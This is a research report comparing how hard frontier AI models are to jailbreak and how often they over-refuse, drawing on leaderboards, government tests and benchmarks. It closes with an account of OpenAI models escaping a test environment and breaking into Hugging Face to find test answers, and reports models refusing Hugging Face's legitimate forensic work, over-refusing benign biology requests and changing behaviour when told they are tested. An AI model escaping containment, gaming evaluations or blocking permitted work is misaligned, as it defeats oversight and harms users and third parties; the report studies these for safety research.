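| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosive | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | None found | None found |

Cyber was Grok 4.5's cheapest domain by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of the four in which the team found jailbreaks by the fuller estimate. The fuller estimate gives less weight to near-copies and to jailbreaks that barely qualify, which may explain the reversal. These figures are a poor basis for deciding in which domain Grok is weakest.

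The ranking of the models is more reliable than the cost estimates. Changing the length of the first check moved Gemini 3.1 Pro's median cost across the domains from $285 to $3,300, and Grok 4.5's from $122 to $925. But Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the effort of an attack by how long it takes an expert. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to achieve a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the older system, using an attack that was already public. Doing the same on the newer system took over 7 hours and required a new attack.

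*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives two more comparisons from the institute's work. The latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, and those from others took about 5 hours. On a single model, a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Because the time varied about 30-fold between kinds of request on one model, compared with about tenfold between providers, a time to jailbreak means little unless the tester also names the kind of request.

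Time is "a pretty rough metric", as Davies called it, partly because it depends on luck. The institute gives one time for each case. If an expert had the same chance of success in every minute of work, the times for two equally hard models would still differ by a factor of at least 10 in about 18% of pairs, and by a factor of at least 40 in about 5%. So chance is a less plausible explanation for the 40-fold difference between the older and newer systems than for the tenfold difference between providers.

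The newer figures are for cyber requests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration error kept the institute from checking the final version. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours.

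FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but its result and the institute's can both be right. Unlike real attackers, the institute's testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring model and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw at once what the filters had flagged. FAR.AI also tested the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, after OpenAI had worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported. But the institute expects more testing to find similar ones, so FAR.AI's result should not reassure anyone worried about a skilled and patient attacker.

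The rule for null results applies to hours as well as dollars. If testers spend 75 hours on a model without finding a universal jailbreak, and their chance of success is the same in every hour, they can say with 95% confidence that people of their skill need at least 25 hours on average to find one.

### What these costs leave out

An estimate of what it costs to find a jailbreak applies only to the method used. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) on automated searches for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, which would cost more than $700,000 even at a dollar an hour. With the best jailbreak from this search, the model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks in early testing, and none after OpenAI added safeguards. The institute's experts, who had privileged access, found working jailbreaks within hours.

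FAR.AI's low cost figures are stronger evidence that a model is weak than its high figures are that a model is robust, because an attacker will want the cheapest method available. If a tester finds a jailbreak for $58, the cheapest method costs at most $58 for someone with the same tools. But a tester who spends thousands of dollars and finds nothing may have missed a cheap method.

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes the prompt in response to the model's answers. These cost more to run but can be especially effective against the best-defended models. According to the launch post, FAR.AI also deliberately held some attacks back. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

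FAR.AI's figures are low, but they still understate the cost for some attackers. They cover only what the provider charges for requests, and they apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They leave out the attacker's time and the cost of replacing banned accounts, which could be considerable for someone who sends a provider hundreds of openly harmful requests.

The two organisations also judge success differently. FAR.AI's judge checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct. The institute looks for jailbreaks whose answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Jailbreaks don't always make a model less capable. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on the hacking tasks with OpenAI's best automated jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

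Also, whoever finds a jailbreak first bears the cost of finding it. If finding one costs $14,000 and 1,000 people use it, the average cost is $14 per person, but those who copy it from a public forum pay nothing. The institute's 10-minute result shows how quickly an expert can work with a jailbreak someone else has published.

How long the low price lasts depends on how soon the provider learns of the jailbreak. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. A model that is expensive to break the first time may therefore stay cheap to misuse for weeks if its provider is slow to learn of the jailbreak or fix it.

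### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

There is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI. FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, alongside the leaderboard as a first common test. To meet it, a model's safeguards must stop any known or easily found jailbreak of the listed kinds from reliably getting usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

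Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fall short of FAR.AI's standard. FAR.AI takes this to mean that an attacker can break them with techniques that other companies already defend against. The leaderboard supports this well, because Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same candidate attacks. Timm and colleagues also say that developers can meet the standard simply by adopting defences that others have described publicly. That may understate the work, since they attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of development and testing.

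Passing means much less, because the standard covers only fixed attacks in a few domains, and FAR.AI says that a model which meets it may not be secure. The standard also sets no limit on over-refusal, so a model that refused every question would pass. Future passes may be less informative too, because FAR.AI gave developers an unredacted report that they can use to block the attacks in the test. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change and to add results for new models. Since the July results, OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra, which refused far more of the company's own cyber jailbreak tests than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

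## How much hosted models differ, and why

In FAR.AI's tests, Claude and GPT models resisted the attacks, while jailbreaking Grok and Gemini cost less than $300. But that result comes from one team's attacks and covers only requests about weapons and hacking. Other researchers have tested the same developers' models with different requests, attacks and judges. If the ranking stays the same across these tests, it probably reflects the models themselves; otherwise, it may reflect the testing methods.

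### Plain requests

The measured gap between models depends on which harmful requests they are tested with. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores from a Stanford benchmark on which 1 is perfect. Six models from six developers scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on one set of requests, SimpleSafetyTests. On a harder set, HarmBench, the same six models scored 0.98 (GPT-5), 0.92 (Claude Sonnet 4.5), 0.66 (Llama 4 Maverick), 0.65 (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 0.47 (DeepSeek R1) and 0.40 (Grok 4).

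A model that refuses to help with a crime may still agree to persuade other people to commit it. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models tried to persuade a user of a given view when instructed to. On topics that almost everyone considers harmful, such as mass murder and human trafficking, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro tried nearly every time, without a jailbreak, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried in only 35% of cases. When FAR.AI first ran the test, in August 2025, even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of cases, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had improved while Google's had become worse.

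Part of Gemini's result comes from the wording of the instructions, which described a research study and urged the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Without those two sentences, Gemini 3 Pro still tried to persuade 75% of the time, far more often than the other two models. The test counts attempts, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have changed their mind.

In a 2026 pilot test, counter-terrorism specialists sent single plain requests about terrorism to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Almost a third of the answers gave meaningful help beyond what an ordinary web search would have found. The models refused outright 57% of the time. Another 15% of answers warned about the danger but still supplied the content. Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, followed closely by China's MiniMax.

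Outsiders had altered two of the models in the sample to remove their refusals, and these two complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received about the same number of requests, leaving those two out would lower the share of helpful answers to somewhat under 30%.

### Attacks that adapt to refusals

Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, ran one automated attack on ten large models, using 100 harmful requests for each. The attack takes place over a conversation and changes its approach when the model refuses. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks and scored the answers from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. Nearly all the models are open-weight, but Young used them as released, through a cloud service.

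| Model | Parameters, billions | Attack success rate | Queries used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 | 100% | 893 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 | 100% | 1,392 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 | 99% | 2,619 |
| GLM-4.6 | 357 | 99% | 7,624 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 97% | 4,170 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 671 | 96% | 10,325 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 | 78% | 24,456 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | 73% | 24,301 |
| MiniMax M2 | 230 | 55% | 13,063 |
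| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1,000 | 42% | 8,658 |

The attack succeeded on 96% to 100% of the requests for six models and on 42% to 78% for four others. The last column counts every query, including those to the attacking model and the judge. This count can differ widely between models with similar success rates. Attacking Cogito 2.1 took more than eleven times as many queries as attacking Mistral Large 3, although their success rates were only four points apart.

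The order of the four strongest models is less certain. The attack drops lines of conversation that look unpromising, and it sent about a third as many queries to Kimi K2 Thinking as to either gpt-oss model. A more persistent attacker might have narrowed the gap between their results.

A small safety classifier rechecked 500 conversations and agreed with DeepSeek on 78.8% of them. DeepSeek labeled 74 conversations harmful that the classifier did not, and the classifier labeled 32 harmful that DeepSeek did not, so DeepSeek's harmful rate was about 8 percentage points higher. An error of that size can't explain the gap between 42% and 97% unless it was concentrated almost entirely in a few models.

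Models can also rank differently under attack than on standard benchmarks. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models. On the benchmarks, GPT-5.2 gave safe answers 91.6% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 88.1%, ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 82.1%, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 80.2% and Grok 4.1 Fast 66.6%. Under established jailbreaks, GPT-5.2 stayed first with a score of 54.3%, but Grok 4.1 Fast rose from last to second with 46.4%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 41.2%, Qwen3-VL 33.4% and Doubao 31.4%.

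The benchmark average is a rough guide to refusals. One of its five parts is a multiple-choice test of social bias, on which scores ranged from 45% to 99%, so a model can have a low average without helping anyone do harm. For three parts, the researchers used an open-source Qwen model to remove easy questions, which may have made the remaining questions unusually hard for Qwen3-VL.

### Government tests and the models of late 2026

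The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tried a common jailbreak on overtly malicious requests. DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, and the American reference models to 8%. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights instead of using the company's service. The comparison may therefore have been slightly uneven, because it left out any filters on that service.

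FAR.AI's later test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro makes it unlikely that missing filters were the main reason. In *Security Stress Test*, the model refused every plain request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged for anyone with access to the developer interface.

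CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute also jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with exploit development and offensive hacking without objection.

American models also help with harmful requests if someone puts in enough effort. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators triggered safeguards on all four but still got usable help planning an attack from each in under 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. They used a bombing scenario on two platforms and an attack on the electricity grid on the other two. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few tests to compare the platforms.

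Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* reports that the investigators used that spring's consumer versions, including the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, OpenAI later sent the requests behind 325 of the answers to GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them. This test is easy for a newer model, because a real attacker would have changed the requests once they stopped working.

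A model that refuses harmful requests in chat can comply with them in another setting. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) describes a test in which the evaluation firm Robocurve connected models to a robot arm and plainly asked them to do dangerous things, such as mixing bleach with ammonia. GPT-6 Astra attempted 97 of 100 tasks and refused none. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 20, all requests to stab a baby doll.

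In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a tracker that covers even newer models. Google's two Gemini 4 models best resisted malicious instructions hidden in material they were processing, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Attacks on them succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, and Anthropic's models were close behind. This measures whether an outsider can turn a model against its user, so a model could do well and still help a user with bad intentions. In the tracker's tests, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse also weakened under sustained pressure.

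### Which rankings recur

Four developers appear in enough tests to compare their positions. One test, *aiXamine* (2026), scored models against three well-known families of jailbreak. The table converts every result to a score out of 100, where higher is safer. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute: HarmBench | 92 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 98 (GPT-5) | 65 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 40 (Grok 4) |
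| *aiXamine*: known jailbreaks | 98 (Claude 4.5) | 90 (GPT-5) | 70 (Gemini 3) | 78 (Grok 4.1) |
| Ma and colleagues: known jailbreaks | Not tested | 54 (GPT-5.2) | 41 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 46 (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Conley and Chang: conversations | 89 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 75 (GPT-5.4) | 27 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 57 with reasoning, 12 without (Grok 4.1 Fast) |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models lead every row, though not always in the same order. They also did best in FAR.AI's jailbreak searches and in its persuasion test. This lead is the most dependable finding in these comparisons because it holds when the requests, the attacks and the judge change.

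The evidence doesn't support a fixed ranking of Google and xAI. Gemini did better than Grok on HarmBench and in FAR.AI's searches, but worse on both sets of known jailbreaks. In Cisco's conversations, the order depends on whether Grok reasons before it answers. The model versions also change from row to row.

DeepSeek's models were weak against jailbreaks in every test that included them. R1 scored 52 in *aiXamine*, mostly because it resisted only 11% of the adaptive attacks. Attacks on V3.1 and V4-Pro almost always succeeded in Young's and FAR.AI's tests.

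Qwen's results vary most. Two Qwen3.5 models scored above 99 in *aiXamine*, ahead of Claude, whereas Qwen3-VL scored only 33 against Ma and colleagues' jailbreaks. These are different models, so both results could be right. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) also gives a larger Qwen3.5 model a fairly high security score of 93.2, compared with 98.0 for Claude Fable 5.

A near-perfect score against well-known jailbreaks may overstate a model's robustness. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models and found that three of the large ones gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts than to plain requests. One explanation they offer is that these models react to the look of a jailbreak rather than to the harmful request inside it.

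Differences in testing probably exaggerate the lead of hosted models over open-weight ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of 56 models that tests hosted models through their developers' own services and open-weight models locally, without filters. This is realistic, because attackers would use the models in the same ways, but the resulting gap mixes the effects of training and filtering. Filters can't account for the whole lead, however, because Claude and GPT still did much better than Gemini when Cisco's team tested all three without content filters.

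### Investment, policy and the kind of harm

The most likely cause of the gaps is that some developers have worked harder than others on the kinds of misuse that testers measure. Gleave gives this explanation in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), where he says some developers have built mitigations for a large part of the problem and others have not. The evidence is indirect because none of these studies compares what developers spend on safeguards.

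Some of the best evidence on why hosted models differ comes from comparing two versions of Grok. Timm and colleagues found ten expert-built biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. A general improvement would probably have shown up in more than one domain, so work aimed at biology is a better explanation.

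Uneven effort would also explain why refusals vary so much by subject. In the terrorism pilot, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning and autonomous operations. MiniMax M2 complied with one of Young's ten requests about violence and seven of the ten about privacy. But of Young's 100 requests, 79 succeeded on at least eight of the ten models.

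Some of what testers count as failure may be the developer's choice. In the persuasion test, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused nearly all requests on plainly harmful topics, but only 15% to 20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or argue for undermining human control. Since both models can refuse to persuade, their compliance on these topics looks more like a policy than a weakness. Kimi K3's help with exploits is harder to interpret, because professional penetration testers also want that help.

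A developer's policy on claims that a model can't verify also affects how often the model refuses. When the counter-terrorism specialists kept the technical content of a request the same but changed the stated reason from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Developers may have intended some of that rise. Artificial Analysis tries to keep policy differences out of its index by testing only harms that nearly everyone condemns. It leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, on which developers can reasonably disagree.

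### Size and capability

Model size explains little of the difference between developers. In Young's test, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters and Mistral Large 3 with 675 billion both failed on every request. The rank correlation between size and attack success rate was −0.12, close to zero. But with only ten models, a correlation weaker than about 0.65 in either direction can't be distinguished from chance, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

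Comparing models from one developer is fairer, because their safety training is probably more alike. The larger gpt-oss model did five points better than the smaller one in Young's test, but with 100 requests that difference could easily be chance. It did four points better in *aiXamine*. The two Qwen3.5 models, with 27 and 122 billion parameters, did almost equally well.

The main evidence that model size matters comes from the MLCommons tests. Maple and colleagues found that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7% across all eight models. The average rise was about 21 percentage points for the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, which implies almost no average change for the other five. They call the result tentative because they tested so few models.

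General capability is also a poor guide to how well a model is guarded. Kimi K3 is both less guarded and less capable. According to NIST, it reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. But Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the leading models when FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for them. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 is well guarded despite being less capable. F5 gives it 23.7% for average performance and 97.4 for security, compared with 56.3% and 94.7 for the much more capable Claude Opus 5.

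Greater capability could strengthen or weaken a model's refusals. A more capable model may be better at recognizing the purpose of a disguised request, but it may also be better at following a complicated jailbreak that a weaker model would not understand.

### Reasoning before answering

Kimi K2 complied with 97% of Young's requests, and Kimi K2 Thinking, which has the same architecture but reasons at length before answering, complied with 42%. Young treats this as a controlled comparison of reasoning on and off, but it is probably not fully controlled. Moonshot AI released K2 Thinking as a separate model, and NIST evaluated it and counted its downloads separately, so extra training may account for some of the 55-point difference.

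Models that let the user change the reasoning setting provide better evidence. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, was far more resistant in Cisco's conversations with reasoning on. Kowal and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro attempted harmful persuasion about 90% of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25% on its high one. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero on every setting, so more reasoning could hardly lower their rates further.

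Attackers can also exploit a model's reasoning. Young cites earlier work in which an attack on models' visible reasoning cut refusals from 98% to below 2%. The gains measured so far apply to attacks that don't target the reasoning.

### When a newer version is weaker

Models have become harder to jailbreak with known methods over several generations. OpenAI's score in *aiXamine* rose from 51 for GPT-4o to 90 for GPT-5, Anthropic's from 71 for Claude 3.5 to 98 for Claude 4.5, and xAI's from 47 for Grok 3 to 78 for Grok 4.1. Changes from one release to the next are harder to predict. Kowal and colleagues tested one year's Gemini Pro releases and found that the rate of harmful persuasion varied widely, with no overall trend.

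Such a change can have mixed results, as it did for three Anthropic models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1 with the same 7,826 harmful requests. Each model faced an adaptive search, which uses the model's replies to improve the next prompt, and a persuasive rewording that was tried only once. An automated scorer flagged answers, which a panel of five models from different developers then judged. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of the five called it harmful.

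| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Single persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that drew any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Adaptive search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasive rewording, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

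Fable 5 did best and Fable 5.1 worst. Much of Fable 5's advantage against the adaptive search came from giving no answer to nearly half the attempts. Among answered attempts, the search succeeded about equally often on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. But Fable 5.1 was far weaker than Fable 5 against persuasive rewording, even among answered attempts.

The ranking also changes with the subject. On cybersecurity, attacks succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. On child safety, Fable 5.1 was slightly stronger than the other two. Fable 5.1's worst result was on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. These figures don't conflict with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, because Franco's attacks did not have to be reusable and FAR.AI did not test manipulation.

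Fable 5 ranked first however many judges had to agree, but the order of the other two models depended on the number of votes required. Opus 4.8 ranked last when one or two votes out of five were enough, and Fable 5.1 ranked last once three were required.

A bigger problem is that Franco changed the model that wrote the attacks. An older uncensored Qwen model attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer one attacked Fable 5.1 some months later. Franco argues that a better attacker can't be the whole explanation, because it should have raised success rates everywhere, yet the adaptive search succeeded about half as often on child-safety requests against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. That is a fair point, but it doesn't settle the matter for persuasion, where the attacker has only one message and better writing could matter more than in a long search. Franco considers the direction of the change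 reliable but its size uncertain. Testing Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would settle the question, but Franco has not yet done so.

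## Refusing harmless requests, and why refusal rates can rank models wrongly

A tester who sends only harmful requests can't distinguish a model that recognises harm from one that refuses anything that looks risky. The tester also has to send harmless requests and count how many the model refuses.

### The same task with three different targets

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) did this for biology. Their 141 requests form 47 bundles of three, and within a bundle the task stays the same while the target changes. For example, the requests in one bundle are for a plan to design a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is an ordinary human protein in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin that US law controls in the dual-use version.

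Matching matters because models also react to the type of task. The four Claude models refused 10% of benign requests about predicting a protein's structure and 84% of benign requests about designing an enzyme. If the harmless requests had mostly concerned structures and the risky ones enzymes, the models would have seemed to be responding to risk when they were responding only to the task. In matched bundles, every task appears equally often at each level of risk, so the mix of tasks can't create a difference between levels. The match isn't perfect. In the published sample bundle, the dual-use version asks for stronger binding and names different software.

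The researchers sent each request five times to 19 models, all with the same short system prompt. They also wrote 15 control requests that are openly about making something more harmful and have no medical or defensive purpose. Any model with working safeguards should refuse these. The table shows nine of the models. An answer counts as a refusal if it declines or sidesteps the task.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | All 141 requests | Controls refused |
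|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 75.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.3% |

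The last three models each refused one control attempt in 75, so their low refusal rates come from a lack of safeguards rather than good judgement. Amazon Nova Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini and DeepSeek R1 did little better, refusing 9% to 15% of the control attempts.

Kimi K2.6 has the highest refusal rate, but it refused harmless requests almost as often as dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by refusal rate, yet it refused 82% of dual-use requests and only 3% of benign ones. Weidener and colleagues subtract the benign refusal rate from the dual-use rate to get a score called Youden's J, on which Grok comes first with 0.79 and Kimi gets 0.04. The score covers only plain requests, though, and the later Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests.

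Three versions of Claude Opus show that a developer can raise a model's refusal rate without making it refuse more harmful requests. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Opus 4.7 newly refused 23 of the 141 requests, 21 of them benign, and did not stop refusing any. The earlier versions already refused all the dual-use requests, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on those.

This scoring is weak because it treats refusing a dual-use request as correct. These requests still have a legitimate research purpose. For example, a protein that binds a toxin could be the start of a treatment. If the scoring instead counts the 15 control requests as the harmful ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rises from 0.13 to 0.92, second only to Grok's. Gemini therefore looks poor or excellent depending on whether a biologist studying a dangerous pathogen should get an answer, which Weidener and colleagues did not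 have experts judge.

Gemini also hedged often despite its low refusal rate, giving partial help, with caveats or omissions, on 64% of the dual-use requests and full help on only 16%. Of the 18 frontier models (every model except Llama, which the researchers treated as a control), nine refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests and partly helped with at least a tenth. Nobody has yet checked whether those partial answers would be useful to someone with bad intentions.

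The developer's country did not predict how often a model refused benign requests (p = 0.393). Kimi and DeepSeek are both Chinese but are near opposite ends of the table, and the American models are almost as spread out. However, the test compared only ten American models with six Asian ones, and the only European model was Mistral's, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The company mattered far more. Claude models' odds of refusing were about 21 times those of other companies' models (margin of error about 6 to 78). Safety policy was the stated reason for nearly all of Claude's refusals, which suggests that much of the effect comes from filters in front of the model.

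### Telling requests apart and being ready to refuse

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates two reasons why one model may refuse more than another. Imagine that a model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses whatever scores above a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, and a lower c means a model that refuses more readily. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, calculate them as

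d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is about 1.64 and z(5%) is about −1.64.

| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 95% | 40% | 1.64 + 0.25 ≈ 1.9 | −0.7 |
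| Second model | 85% | 5% | 1.04 + 1.64 ≈ 2.7 | 0.3 |

A test with only harmful requests would rank the first model higher, although the second is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If the second model's developer lowered its refusal threshold until it also refused 95% of harmful requests, it would refuse about 15% of harmless ones, compared with the first model's 40%. At its current threshold, though, the second model fails to refuse three times as many harmful requests as the first. A provider might reasonably prefer the first model for requests where a single success could kill many people.

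Youden's J does not make this separation, because moving the threshold changes J even when d′ stays the same. Weidener's figures imply a d′ of about 3.3 for Opus 4.6 and 2.8 for Grok 4.20, which reverses their order on J. The gap is uncertain because Opus 4.6 refused every dual-use request. Since z(100%) is infinite, the calculation needs a small correction, which has a large effect on the result. Counting each request once instead of five times makes the two d′ values nearly equal. The 100% refusal rate also makes the change in Opus 4.7 hard to interpret. Anthropic may simply have lowered the threshold, which would increase refusals of benign requests but could not raise a dual-use refusal rate that was already 100%.

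Gupta and Tanwisuth used the method to measure how system prompts affect 13 models. They tried eight kinds of prompt, some urging refusal and others urging direct answers, clarifying questions or reliance on evidence. The models differed greatly in discriminability, meaning how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones. The prompts mostly moved the threshold for refusing, and all 13 models refused more readily when told to prioritise refusing than when told to prioritise answering. More explicit prompts also led to more refusals without reliably improving discriminability. There is much less evidence for the three hosted models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got at most 30 requests each.

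Models can also refuse more often when they are told they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) told four open-weight models that they were under evaluation. The odds that Qwen3-32B would refuse rose about 3.5-fold for harmful requests and 1.9-fold for harmless ones, so it became more selective as well as more cautious. For Sarvam-M the increases were 2.4-fold and 2.0-fold, which is closer to a general increase in caution. A test that a model recognises may therefore overstate how often it refuses both kinds of request in ordinary use.

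### Counting over-refusals

The choice of harmless requests matters as much as the choice of harmful ones. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), current models refused at most 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, a well-known set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, but between 15% and 45% of those in the newer FalseReject set. A developer could truthfully report almost no over-refusal by choosing XSTest.

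Testers also need to know whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. On a hard set of harmless prompts, a filter blocked 17.4% of the requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The filter therefore caused about three-quarters of the over-refusals, and retraining the model would not change those.

Searching for stock refusal phrases is as unreliable for measuring refusals of harmless requests as it is for measuring jailbreaks. The search put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8% and Opus 5's at 7.0%, an almost fivefold gap. A judge that assessed the answers found 20.9% and 11.5%, a gap of less than twofold. The results differed because GPT-5 mini often opened with a stock refusal phrase and then answered, while Opus 5 often refused in conversational language without using one.

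### The Hugging Face incident

On July 9, 2026, an autonomous AI agent began breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and the attack ended on July 13. Investigators then had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events to find out which credentials the agent had touched and which activity was a decoy.

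Hugging Face's team first sent this material to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked it because it was full of real attack commands and exploit code. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai), and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The team then did in hours what would usually have taken days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company.

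Hugging Face did not know at first who had attacked it. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with the production filters off and their refusals deliberately reduced. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of the test environment and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the two companies realised only on July 20 that they were investigating the same incident.

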